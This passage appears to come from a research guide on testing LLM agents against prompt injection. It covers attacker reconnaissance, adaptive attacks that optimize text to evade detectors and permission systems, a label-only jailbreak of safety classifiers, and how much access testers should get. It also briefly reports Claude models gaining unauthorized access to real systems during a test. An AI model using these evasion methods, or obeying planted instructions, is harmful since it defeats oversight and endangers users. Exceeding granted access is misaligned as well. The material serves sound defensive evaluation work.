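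That explanation is plausible but not proven, because travel tasks may be harder to attack. Hofer and colleagues could check by developing general-purpose injections on travel tasks and testing them on other travel tasks. If these injections worked on GPT-5, knowledge of the domain would be the likely cause.

### When the agent may never read the text

In a real office, an agent opens only some of the files available to it. APEX-Harm reproduces this, so it can measure how much prior information helps an attacker get a planted file noticed. Yang and colleagues ran the same 20 cases on four models, with and without giving the attacker the task keywords. Without the keywords, the attacker had to give the file a generic name, such as one suggesting that the file calculates the final result.

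| Target | ASR without → with keywords | Exposure rate without → with | Gain from being read more | Gain from being obeyed more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30% → 25% | 100% → 100% | 0.0 points | −5.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45% → 50% | 70% → 85% | 9.2 points | −4.2 points |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 55% → 60% | 95% → 100% | 2.9 points | 2.1 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60% → 75% | 80% → 95% | 11.5 points | 3.5 points |

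The last two columns apply the formula above to the published rates. Across the four models, keywords raised the number of successful attacks from 38 to 42 out of 80, and the number of exposed runs from 69 to 76. Agents that had read the text obeyed it 55% of the time in both conditions, so nearly all of the average five-point gain came from agents reading the text more often. The keywords also let the attacker write more relevant instructions, but there is no sign that this made agents more likely to obey them.

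DeepSeek V4 Flash read the planted text in every run without the keywords, so adding them to the filename could not make it read the text more often. Without the keywords, GPT-5.6 Terra missed the text in 30% of runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash missed it in 20%. Both models read it more often when the keywords were added.

The split is approximate because half of the attack types involve a script, and an agent can run a script without reading the instruction that recommends it. This seems uncommon. When Yang and colleagues removed the instruction file in a separate test, GPT-5.6 Terra still ran the attacker's script successfully in 1 of 15 cases, compared with 9 of 15 when the file was there.

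#### Why a better-informed attacker did worse

Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the user's complete request and had a record of the agent doing the same task before. This attacker chose a file that the agent had read in the earlier run and inserted the instruction either at its beginning or near a passage that matched the keywords. The attacker who knew only the keywords created a new, short file.

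| What the attacker knew and did | Terra: ASR | Terra: exposure | Gemini 3.6 Flash: ASR | Gemini 3.6 Flash: exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, new file | 50% | 85% | 75% | 95% |
| Full request and a past run, beginning of an existing file | 0% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Full request and a past run, near matching text in an existing file | 0% | 45% | 10% | 60% |

The likely reason is that a past run shows which file the agent opens but not which part it will see next time. Word and PDF documents in APEX-Harm average 43 pages, and agents tend to search files with short programs and read only the results. In the main tests, running code accounted for 88% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's tool calls. An agent searching a long contract for a date on page 30 may therefore never see an instruction on the first page, whereas it can easily read all of a short new file with a relevant name.

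Even when the agent had read the instruction, it worked less often in existing files than in new ones. Placed near matching text in an existing file, the instruction worked in 2 of the 12 runs in which Gemini 3.6 Flash read it and in none of the 9 in which Terra did. In new files, it worked in 15 of 19 such runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash and 10 of 17 on Terra. Perhaps an order to copy a password looks stranger in the middle of a client's contract than in a working note the attacker wrote around it.

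Extra knowledge can't weaken the best attack available, because the attacker is free to ignore it. The better-informed attacker in this experiment also knew the keywords and could have created the same new file, so the result doesn't show that knowledge weakens an attack. If an informed attacker scores lower in a test, the testers have usually given that attacker a worse method. They should add the uninformed attacker's method to the informed attacker's options before comparing the two.

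#### Monitoring files and using the user's trust

An attacker without keywords can instead watch which files the agent opens and replace one while the agent works. The main APEX-Harm tests ran planted instructions and live replacement on 12 models, with 30 cases each. Attackers who planted instructions knew the keywords, and their attacks averaged an exposure rate of 89% and an ASR of 23%. Live replacement averaged 62% and 17%. Dividing average ASR by average exposure rate gives a success rate once exposed of about 26% for planted instructions and 28% for live replacement.

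Live monitoring therefore made up for much of the missing knowledge, but attackers still had more difficulty getting the text read. The averages combine very different results across models. Live replacement raised the ASR on DeepSeek V4 Flash from 27% to 37% but lowered it on GLM 5.3 Flash from 67% to 37%. The two attacks also used different content, since planted instructions could arrive by email, chat or calendar as well as in files. The results therefore compare two realistic attackers but don't isolate the effect of keywords.

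The user's trust made a much larger difference. When the user asked the agent to run a script that the attacker had secretly replaced, the attack succeeded 81% to 84% of the time. A generic attack script, which required no knowledge of the task, succeeded 73% of the time when the user asked the agent to run it. Scripts that the agent merely found in the workspace succeeded 29% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, is the clearest example. It obeyed none of the planted or live injections but ran the attacker's script in 80% to 100% of cases when the user asked it to. In one of these cases, it tried to read a compiled program, got an error and ran the program anyway. Claude Opus 5 was much more careful and had the lowest overall attack success rate, 8%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 at 20%. The other ten models ranged from 28% to 58%.

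Learning which script the manager's assistant runs every month could therefore help the colleague in sales far more than learning the subject of today's task. Yang and colleagues ran each case only once per model, so differences of a few points between models or attacks could easily change if they repeated the tests.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Many of the effects above are around five points, and a small experiment can't distinguish an effect of that size from chance. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and to want an 80% chance of finding one that exists. If the informed and uninformed attackers face separate sets of cases, each set needs about

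n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

cases, where p₀ and p₁ are the two success rates. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², and the two numbers in the brackets come from the 5% and the 80%. To detect a rise from 50% to 55%:

n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

The experiment would need about 1,560 cases for each attacker, or 3,120 runs in total. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 680 cases for each attacker, because success rates near zero vary less by chance.

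Using the same cases for both attackers usually reduces the number. What matters then is D, the share of cases in which the outcome changes in either direction:

n ≈ 7.85 × D / (p₁ − p₀)²

If the information changes the outcome in 20% of cases, about 630 cases are enough to detect a five-point difference. The saving in cases shrinks as that percentage rises. In one of Han and colleagues' AgentDojo comparisons, adding evidence and urgent wording turned 20 failures into successes and 9 successes into failures among 74 cases, so the outcome changed in 39% of them. At that rate, detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,230 cases. The success rate rose by 14.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 28.4.

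The keyword comparison in APEX-Harm had 20 cases per model. The largest gain was three more successes, on Gemini 3.6 Flash. If the keywords made no difference, each changed outcome would be equally likely to go either way. Even if only three outcomes changed and all favored the informed attacker, the chance of such a one-sided result would be 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. Getting below 5% would require at least six changes, all in the same direction, which would be a gain of 30 percentage points. All four keyword results are well below that, so they are a reasonable guide to how keywords might work but weak evidence that keywords raise the success rate at all.

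Twenty cases can still be enough to detect a large effect. On Terra, the attack succeeded in ten cases when the instruction was in a new file and in none when it was at the beginning of an existing file. If placement made no difference, the chance of all ten changes going the same way would be about 0.2%. The evidence that placement matters is therefore much stronger than the evidence that keywords do.

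The 1.9-point gain from using the correct names in AgentDojo could be zero, since its margin of error is about 5.5 points, based on 629 cases for each version and no adjustment for shared cases. The 22-point penalty for a wrong name is far outside that margin.

Repeating the same cases helps less than adding new ones, because an injection that works once on a case will often work again. If testers run each case m times, the number of runs n is worth only about

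n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent cases, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. Hofer and colleagues ran 80 task pairs 24 times each, or 1,920 runs for each attack. If ρ were 0.5, those runs would carry about as much information as 154 independent cases. This is ample for a difference of 26 points but not for one of half a point.

Getting enough different cases is likely to be a bigger obstacle than paying to run them. Yang and colleagues spent $103 and about an hour and a half on 180 runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash. At that rate, 3,120 runs would cost about $1,800 and take 25 hours. But the 180 cases in APEX-Harm are variations on 15 tasks, and somebody would have to write many more.

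Measuring exposure instead of ASR can reduce the number of cases a test needs. Across the four models in the keyword comparison, the exposure rate rose from 86% to 95%. Detecting that rise takes about 170 independent cases for each attacker, roughly a ninth of the number needed to detect a rise in ASR from 50% to 55%. Testers who mainly want to know whether a piece of information makes a model more likely to read an attack can therefore run a much smaller experiment.

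### When reconnaissance is worth the effort

The success rate is exposure times obedience, so a fact that gets the planted text read is most valuable when the agent would probably miss the text otherwise and would probably obey it once read. Suppose the furniture maker's assistant opens 10% of the stranger's emails and obeys 40% of the planted instructions it reads. The stranger then succeeds 4% of the time. If a subject line about the manager's current project got 60% of the emails opened, the success rate would rise to 24%. If the assistant already opened 95% of the emails, even the best subject line could add only two percentage points.

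The supplier is close to that second position, because the assistant opens his invoices anyway. More information can help him only by making the false invoice more convincing. The evidence on names suggests a gain near zero, and the evidence on past conversations suggests a gain of around five points. He might gain more if the assistant runs on a model that follows only text that fits its work, but he already knows from years of dealings what an invoice to this firm looks like.

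Reconnaissance adds little when the attacker has a strong model to write the injections and the target readily follows generic ones, as Qwen3-4B did. Using reconnaissance to get the target to read an injection adds nothing if the target never follows the injections it reads. Claude Sonnet 5 read the planted instructions in 83% of APEX-Harm's 30 cases that contained them and never followed them, so a better filename would not have helped. Information could still help against such a target if it led the attacker to a different method, such as replacing a script that the user trusts.

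For the furniture maker, this means testing the stranger's attack with and without knowledge of the manager's current project, and recording how often the assistant opens the email. For the supplier, exposure is a minor issue, so the testers should focus on the invoice's content. Both tests should use the strongest attacker model their budget allows, since a weak one would make the information look more important than it is.

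## Testing against an attacker who learns from responses and knows the defense

The experiments above varied what an attacker had learned about the user or the task beforehand. An attacker can have two other advantages that are easy to confuse with this prior knowledge. One is feedback, which is what the attacker sees of the target's response to each attempt. It helps only if the attacker can try again. The other is knowledge of the defense, meaning the filter, instruction or permission system that is supposed to stop the attack.

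An attacker may learn from a system's responses without knowing its defense, or the reverse. The furniture maker's supplier reads the assistant's reply to every email he sends but knows only that some filter exists. Someone else could download the same filter and study it for months, yet get only one try at the manager's inbox and never learn the result. Researchers use "adaptive" for both kinds of attacker, so a paper's title may not reveal which kind they tested. As before, an adaptive attack here means one aimed at a specific defense.

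### Learning from failed attempts

An attacker who makes more attempts is more likely to succeed, even without learning from them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. Ten independent attempts, each with a 4.7% chance of success, would produce at least one success 38% of the time, so repetition alone could explain the rise to 33.6%.

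In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tried to measure the effect of learning. They had three language models attack one another, and themselves, in 21 scenarios. In one, a model drafting replies to customers must not include a certain referral code. In another, a model judging a scientific paper must not let a forged message in the author's rebuttal lead it to accept the paper. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw its earlier attempts, the responses and the scorer's verdicts, while the defender started afresh each time. Each pairing of attacker and defender fought five battles per scenario, 945 in all.

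| Defender | ASR, first round only | ASR within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Jain and colleagues gave the range for 15 rounds as 8.3% to 19.0%. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 15 independent tries about 14% of the time, so repetition could account for most of the rise.

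Better evidence for learning comes from a smaller control experiment on three of the scenarios. Attackers who could see their history won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers who could not won none of 36, with the same limit of 15 attempts. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance. However, the attackers without a history couldn't see their own earlier attempts either, so they may have kept writing similar attacks. Some of the gain may therefore come from avoiding repetition, which requires no feedback from the target. A third group that could see its earlier attempts but not the responses would separate the two effects.

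The target's memory also matters. In another control, attackers won 57.4% of battles when the defender forgot each round and 31.5% when it remembered earlier rounds. Anyone testing an office assistant should therefore state whether it can see, for example, that the same supplier sent four odd emails last week.

#### What the attacker gets to see

An attacker learns little from knowing only that an attempt failed. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Divide and Inject* that the agent may have ignored the planted text completely, or may have tried the right action with the wrong recipient. Their attack uses a language model to score each failure from 1 to 9 by how far the agent got, and to explain what went wrong. This requires the agent's full record of tool calls, which the attacker has only while building the attack. Once the text is finished, the attacker places it where the agent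 will find it. A threat model should list the feedback available to the attacker in each of these two phases separately.

Lee and colleagues' attack succeeded 61.4% of the time on average across seven models, compared with 32.8% for a rival attack. They gave both attacks the same scores and explanations, so the gap measures the effect of the paper's other idea, not the value of detailed feedback. That idea is to split the malicious instruction into fragments that the agent has to put back together.

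An attacker can also get graded feedback from outcomes alone. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, assume an attacker who places one text where many users' agents will read it and counts the successes. Somebody who redirects payments to their own account, for example, never sees the failures but can easily count the payments that arrive. The score of a text x over a set of user requests C is

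S(x) = Σ 1[the agent carries out the attacker's goal in case c], summed over every c in C

where 1[...] is one if the statement is true and zero if it is false. A text that works in six cases out of ten is a better starting point for the next attempt than one that works in two, although each case returned only a yes or a no.

### Four levels of knowledge about the defense

Attackers' knowledge of the defense can vary as much as their knowledge of the task. Distinguishing four levels of knowledge about the defense is enough for most tests.

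| What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of any defense | Nothing deliberate, though feedback may lead them around it | A stranger who has never heard of injection filters |
| Aware that one exists | Avoid wording that common defenses look for, and try several styles | The supplier, whose harmless invoice the filter once blocked |
| Knows the design | Write text that passes this particular check | A customer who has read the vendor's technical paper |
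| Holds a copy | Try thousands of texts on the check before sending one | Anyone who knows the name of an open-source filter |

A small discovery can move an attacker several rows down. For example, the colleague in sales knows the name of the assistant's filter. If the filter is open source, he can get a copy within minutes, but he would still have to guess the company's settings.

The clearest measurement of how much this knowledge helps an attacker comes from tests of a defense called MELON. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarize what the tools returned. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from planted text, so MELON flags it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked MELON on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. A fixed, handwritten attack succeeded 23% of the time. An automated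 search given no information about MELON reached 76%, because some of the texts it found happened to work only in the run with the user's request. When the researchers gave the search a description of exactly how MELON works, it produced texts that gave the model different instructions for the summarizing run, and success rose to 95%.

Knowing the defense therefore raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, while searching for an attack instead of reusing an old one raised it by 53. With no defense, the search succeeded every time.

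In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) defended an image classifier by having many classifiers vote on altered versions of each picture, and tested the defense at four levels of attacker knowledge, from "zero-knowledge" to white-box. The attackers who knew the defense used the fast gradient method from 2014, which takes a single step. The defense still lowered the error rate by 10 to 20% in most of these tests and made each attack take five times as long to compute. People still make the mistake of testing informed attackers with a single-step method, which can't show what those attackers would achieve with a better one.

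### How an attacker builds an adaptive attack

The attacker starts by finding out what the defense checks. Some filters look for text that resembles an instruction, and others for text that no person would write. A permission system checks the action rather than the text. The attacker then searches for an input that achieves the attack's original goal and also passes the check, studies the failures and searches again.

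Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, put the second step into a formula. Their attacker has white-box access to the agent and to a detector that screens what its tools return. GCG, the gradient-guided search described earlier, normally minimizes a loss that falls as the agent becomes more likely to obey. They added a second loss, which falls as the detector becomes more likely to let the text through:

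L_joint = α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each part counts. Suppose α is 0.5 and each loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the attacker wants to raise. One text has an 80% chance of being obeyed but only a 2% chance of passing the detector, which gives a joint loss of 2.07. Another has a 40% chance of being obeyed and a 50% chance of passing, which gives 0.80. The joint search keeps the second text because its loss is lower. A search on L_attack alone would keep the first, which the detector would nearly always catch.

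A detector that Zhan and colleagues took from the company Protect AI flagged 61% of the original attacks. After the joint search, it flagged 1% of attacks on one agent and 10% on the other.

Other defenses require different changes to the search. A perplexity filter flags improbable text, such as the gibberish GCG produces, so the attacker switches to a method that builds readable sentences word by word. A paraphrasing defense rewrites outside text before the agent reads it, so Zhan and colleagues searched for an input that the paraphraser would turn into a working attack.

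An attacker without gradients can follow the same plan. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects the best and updates the method. In their automated search, one language model rewrote earlier attempts, another scored the results from 1 to 10, and the program kept a varied collection of the best texts. In tests against filters, the search also received the filter's verdict and confidence score. This favors the attacker, since a real one would usually need a copy of the filter to see the score.

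### What happened to published defenses

Zhan and colleagues tested eight defenses on 100 cases with two small open-weight models, and every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time. On the agent built on Llama 3 8B, the benchmark's original attack had succeeded only 9% of the time with no defense. Part of the increase must therefore come from optimizing the text, which would probably have helped against the undefended agent too. They didn't report results for optimized attacks on that agent, so the study shows that the defenses failed but not how much knowing the defenses helped the attacker.

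In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defenses. Most of the defenses had reported attack success near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For agents, they ran the search on 80 AgentDojo cases with a limit of 800 queries each. The table gives their results for some of the defenses on two then-current models.

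| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack → search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack → search | User tasks completed with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted outside text | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 75% |
| Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard, a filter | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 72% |
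| PIGuard, a filter | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack failed on GPT-5 Mini in every row, including the one with no defense. Even a filter that did nothing would therefore have appeared perfectly secure when tested on that model with that attack.

The defenses look slightly better in the table than in the paper's summary. PIGuard reduced the search's success on Gemini from 100% to 71% and raised the median number of queries before the first success from 13 to 46. It also nearly halved the share of user tasks the agent completed. Spotlighting seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini but not Gemini, though Nasr and colleagues ran only one search per case and expect a larger budget to close the gap.

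People did better than the search. More than 500 entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, the best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, and the participants together succeeded in all of them. Participants were not told whether a defense was running, but they had excellent feedback because they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked.

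Ma and colleagues later automated a weaker attacker, who knows only what kinds of defense exist and sees only successes. On the older GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten defenses they tested had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. Their search made attacks work again against four of the five, all except Progent. The success rate against PIGuard, for example, rose from 0% to 28.0%.

### A defense that held

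Progent checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Ordinary code does the checking, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. But a language model writes the permissions from the user's request, and can widen them when a tool's output seems to justify it.

Narisetty and colleagues aimed their adaptive attack at that language model. They disguised the malicious action as a routine, already approved step, hoping the model would add it to the list. They ran the test three times on AgentDojo, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and to write the permissions.

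| Area | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The fall from 25.8% to 4.2% is good evidence that Progent stops ordinary attacks, but the 2.6% is much weaker evidence that it stops adaptive ones. The lower score means only that the new method was worse, as with the better-informed attacker who scored lower in APEX-Harm. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey. An attacker who picked the better of the two attacks for each area would average 4.8%.

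Narisetty and colleagues tested one handwritten template, with no search and no gradients, on the first eight user tasks in each area. The three runs agreed closely, but they repeated the same cases with the model's randomness turned off, so the agreement shows only that the measurement is repeatable. The office tasks provide no evidence of how well Progent blocks attacks, because the agent ignored the planted text there even without Progent. With Progent, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds defenses of this type, though they acknowledge that their low figure may reflect a weak attack.

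Other results are consistent with this. Progent's developers reported success rates of 0.5% to 4.2% for their adaptive attacks on GPT-4o, and Ma and colleagues' search, which did adapt to feedback, failed to make the attack work again. None of these studies tested an attack that uses only actions the permissions already allow. If the furniture maker's manager asks her assistant to answer the supplier's email, the permissions must let it write to the supplier. An injection that made the assistant include rival suppliers' quotes in that reply would need no new permission.

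The study by Nasr and colleagues left out defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its tool calls before reading any outside content, because injections could not succeed against them in most of the study's scenarios. That is a point in favor of such defenses, though they suit fewer tasks. The best-known evidence against published defenses therefore does not cover this kind.

### The dispute over secrecy

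Nasr and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. They also don't count the computing power an attack needs as protection, unless it is more than current technology could provide. So they consider a defense broken if an attacker can defeat it with a day of computing on a cluster of rented processors. They advise companies to tell human testers about every defense in the system.

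Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue for keeping defenses secret. They ran nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers, some of them defended, for example by training on adversarial examples. Attacks worked best when the surrogate model and the target were both defended or both undefended, so merely announcing that a model has a defense can help an attacker choose the right surrogate. They also argue that owners can keep white-box attackers out by guarding the weights, and can largely stop query attacks by limiting the number of queries.

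Their numbers support a modest version of this claim. On small images, undefended surrogates beat the best defended one by 49 percentage points when the target had no defense. When the target had a defense, even the least effective defended surrogate beat the undefended ones, but only by 4.6 points. On the larger ImageNet images, the gaps were 25 and 1.7 points. An attacker who can't tell whether the target has a defense should therefore usually assume it doesn't, because a wrong guess may lose only a few points. The loss can be bigger when the alternative is a more effective defended surrogate, and for some attacks the choice of surrogate changed the damage by a factor of 3.7. All of this assumes a single attempt, since an attacker with two can send one image made with each kind of surrogate.

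#### Limits on queries

The argument about rate limits is stronger, and a jailbreak from February 2026 is a good test of it. Anthropic protects some Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers. People spent about 3,700 hours attacking an earlier version and found only one universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for almost any question. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes an automated attack that beat the classifiers using only whether each query was flagged.

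The difficulty is that a classifier flags a clearly harmful question whatever small change the attacker makes, so every change looks equally useless. Davies and colleagues replaced some of the question's characters with noise, which makes a flag less likely. They kept the noisy versions that some of their current attack texts got past the classifier and others didn't. On these, a slightly better text shows up as a few more passes. They measured the share that passed,

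f(a) = (1/|X|) Σ C(a, x), summed over every noisy version x in the set X

where C is 1 if the classifier lets attack text a and question x through together, and 0 if it flags them. They kept changes that raised the score, then reduced the noise until none was left. The label-only attacks on image classifiers use a similar trick to turn yes-or-no answers into a number.

Hiding the classifier's design and scores did not stop this attack, but made it conspicuous. The search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against the input classifier on GPT-5. The queries cost only $330 and $210, but they triggered many flags, and Davies and colleagues used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. If a company closed each account after 100 flags and half of the 660,000 queries raised one, an attacker would need 3,300 accounts. The method also took months to develop,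 and Davies and colleagues withheld some of the details. They recommend that companies monitor patterns across many queries, because judging each exchange separately isn't enough.

Bans would probably stop most people from running that search, but they do less against anyone who obtains the resulting attack text, because it also works on questions it was not built for. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), the same method got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the deployed classifier on three Claude models and reduced the models' performance by less than 5%.

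Many attacks on agents also need far fewer queries. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually found its first success within 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defense, and the best human participant needed about 50 in some scenarios. No rate limit that ordinary customers would accept can stop 50 queries. If the attacker rehearses on a separate copy of the agent, the target's owner can't limit those queries at all.

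On this evidence, secrecy and bans are worth having, and they protect best against an attacker who has only one attempt or needs hundreds of thousands. They shouldn't count toward the strength of the defense, because an owner can't restore a secret after it leaks. A tester can measure how much a particular secret matters by running the attack twice, once with the defense's design disclosed and once without. For MELON, withholding the design lowered the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded three times in four.

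### Telling a weak attack from a strong defense

An attack may fail against a defended target because the defense works or because the attack is weak. The easiest way to find out is to run the attack on the same target with the defense switched off. If it fails there too, as the fixed attack did on GPT-5 Mini, the test provides no evidence about the defense. It also helps to ask the agent directly to carry out the attacker's goal. Narisetty and colleagues did this for the office tasks and found that the agent could achieve only three of the six goals.

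When a defense has several parts, the testers should record which part stopped the attack. In the Progent test, they could log whether the language model widened the permissions and whether the agent then tried the malicious action. If the permissions widened but the agent didn't try the action, the injection was too weak and a better one might get through. If the agent tried it and the program blocked it, the defense worked.

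Evaluators should plot the attacker's success against the number of attempts, since a curve that is still rising when testing ends gives no reason to think the target is safe. The curve in Jain and colleagues' experiment was still rising after 15 rounds. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, most of the defenses that eventually leaked still looked strong after 25 rounds. A flat curve doesn't prove that the target is safe either. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker by reinforcement learning against a defense called Data Sentinel, it scored badly for some time, had a few partial successes by chance, and then improved rapidly.

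More than one attacker should test the defense. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 won 53 of its 315 battles as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won 17. All three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, though with three times as many battles. At least one person should also try to break the defense by hand, ideally the person who built it, who knows best where it is likely to fail.

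Scoring can miss successful attacks or count false ones. Jain and colleagues' main check ignored forbidden text in some parts of the output, such as refusals. When they searched the whole output, the count rose from 108 successes to 152, and one scenario went from none in 45 battles to 24. Some of the added successes were harmless, because the model was only repeating what the attacker had written. An attacker model trained by Nasr and colleagues earned high scores by repeating a phrase until the target echoed it, which is little evidence about the defense. Testers need to read a sample of both the successes and the failures.

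Finally, the testers should write down before each attack why they expect it to work and what would prove them wrong. Mao and colleagues built their system for attacking coding agents around this rule because, when an old attack stops working, the failure alone doesn't show whether the developer fixed the weakness or the attack just doesn't suit the new case. For example, the testers might expect an attack to work because the agent carries out a privileged change without checking who owns a file. If the record shows the agent checking, the explanation is wrong. If the agent never checked and the attack still failed, the weakness may well be there, and the testers should try again with a different text.

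## Deciding how much access to give the testers

Several of the checks above need the owner's cooperation, because testers can't switch off a defense, read an agent's tool calls or see which part of a filter stopped an attack without it. Whoever commissions a test therefore has to choose between treating the testers as outsiders and giving them the system prompt, the source code, the reasoning traces (text that a model writes while working out its answer) or the weights.

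A customer has less to share with testers than a developer does. The furniture maker can hand over the assistant's settings and logs, but the vendor controls the source code and the model's developer controls the weights.

### The case for more access

Testers have much less time than attackers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In a week or two, evaluators can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. An attacker can work on a released product for years. Giving testers information at the start makes up for some of that difference.

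Secrets also leak. Attackers already extract system prompts, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites the image generator Stable Diffusion as a model that leaked. The paper also cites experiments in which a small amount of further training, called fine-tuning, undid most of a language model's safety training. Testers who can fine-tune the model can find out before a leak what an attacker would gain from it.

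Casper and colleagues mainly argue that testers with inside access find flaws sooner, even in a system that the public can reach only through an API. Many query-only attacks use thousands of queries to estimate a gradient that a tester with the weights can calculate directly. Testers can use source code and internal test results to decide where to look. Inside access also lets them test each part of the system separately.

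The point about gradients is strong for image classifiers but weaker for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the best attacks on language models often come from human experts rather than white-box optimization. GCG's poor results compared with TAP's also support this. For an agent, prompts, code and logs are therefore probably more useful to testers than weights.

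Testers also need more than access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied three resources in simulated audits: access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and computing power (the size of the program that analyzed the results). Queries and computing power mattered more than access for measuring how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had replaced the model's real answers. For detecting lies by language models, seeing one layer of the model's internal values helped a lot, and seeing more added little. On kinds of lies the auditor had not trained on, more access sometimes didn't help, while more computing power still did.

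These were audits, not attacks, and two of the three used small classifiers. Still, they suggest that a developer who won't share a model's internals can sometimes make up for it by allowing testers more queries or more time.

Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators given access could leak the weaknesses they find, misuse a version of the model that has no safety training, or work out the model's size from the probabilities it returns. Casper and colleagues propose letting testers run their analyses on the developer's servers, so that the weights never leave those servers, or having testers work in a secure room on site. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass secrets to competitors, because AI companies regularly hire each other's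 researchers.

Testing capable models also risks harming systems outside the test. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes tests in which three Claude models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. The models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because of a configuration error in an outside evaluator's test environment. A developer who switches off safeguards for a test therefore also has to check how well the testers can contain the model.

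### The case for testing as an outsider would

Some researchers think the field already assumes attackers have too much access. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and that this is why security staff have not prioritized defenses against adversarial examples. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

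They then studied a security company's phishing detector, which used a neural network to recognize fake websites. In July 2022, it could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, so human experts had to sort them. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

This is good evidence that simple tricks worked, but weaker evidence that nobody used sophisticated ones. A page that made the detector confidently wrong would not have been among the uncertain cases. Incident reports also seldom record how an attacker produced an input. Apruzzese and colleagues ask in their conference slides whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

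Their stronger point is that an attacker will choose the method that works with the fewest resources, including people's time as well as queries. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

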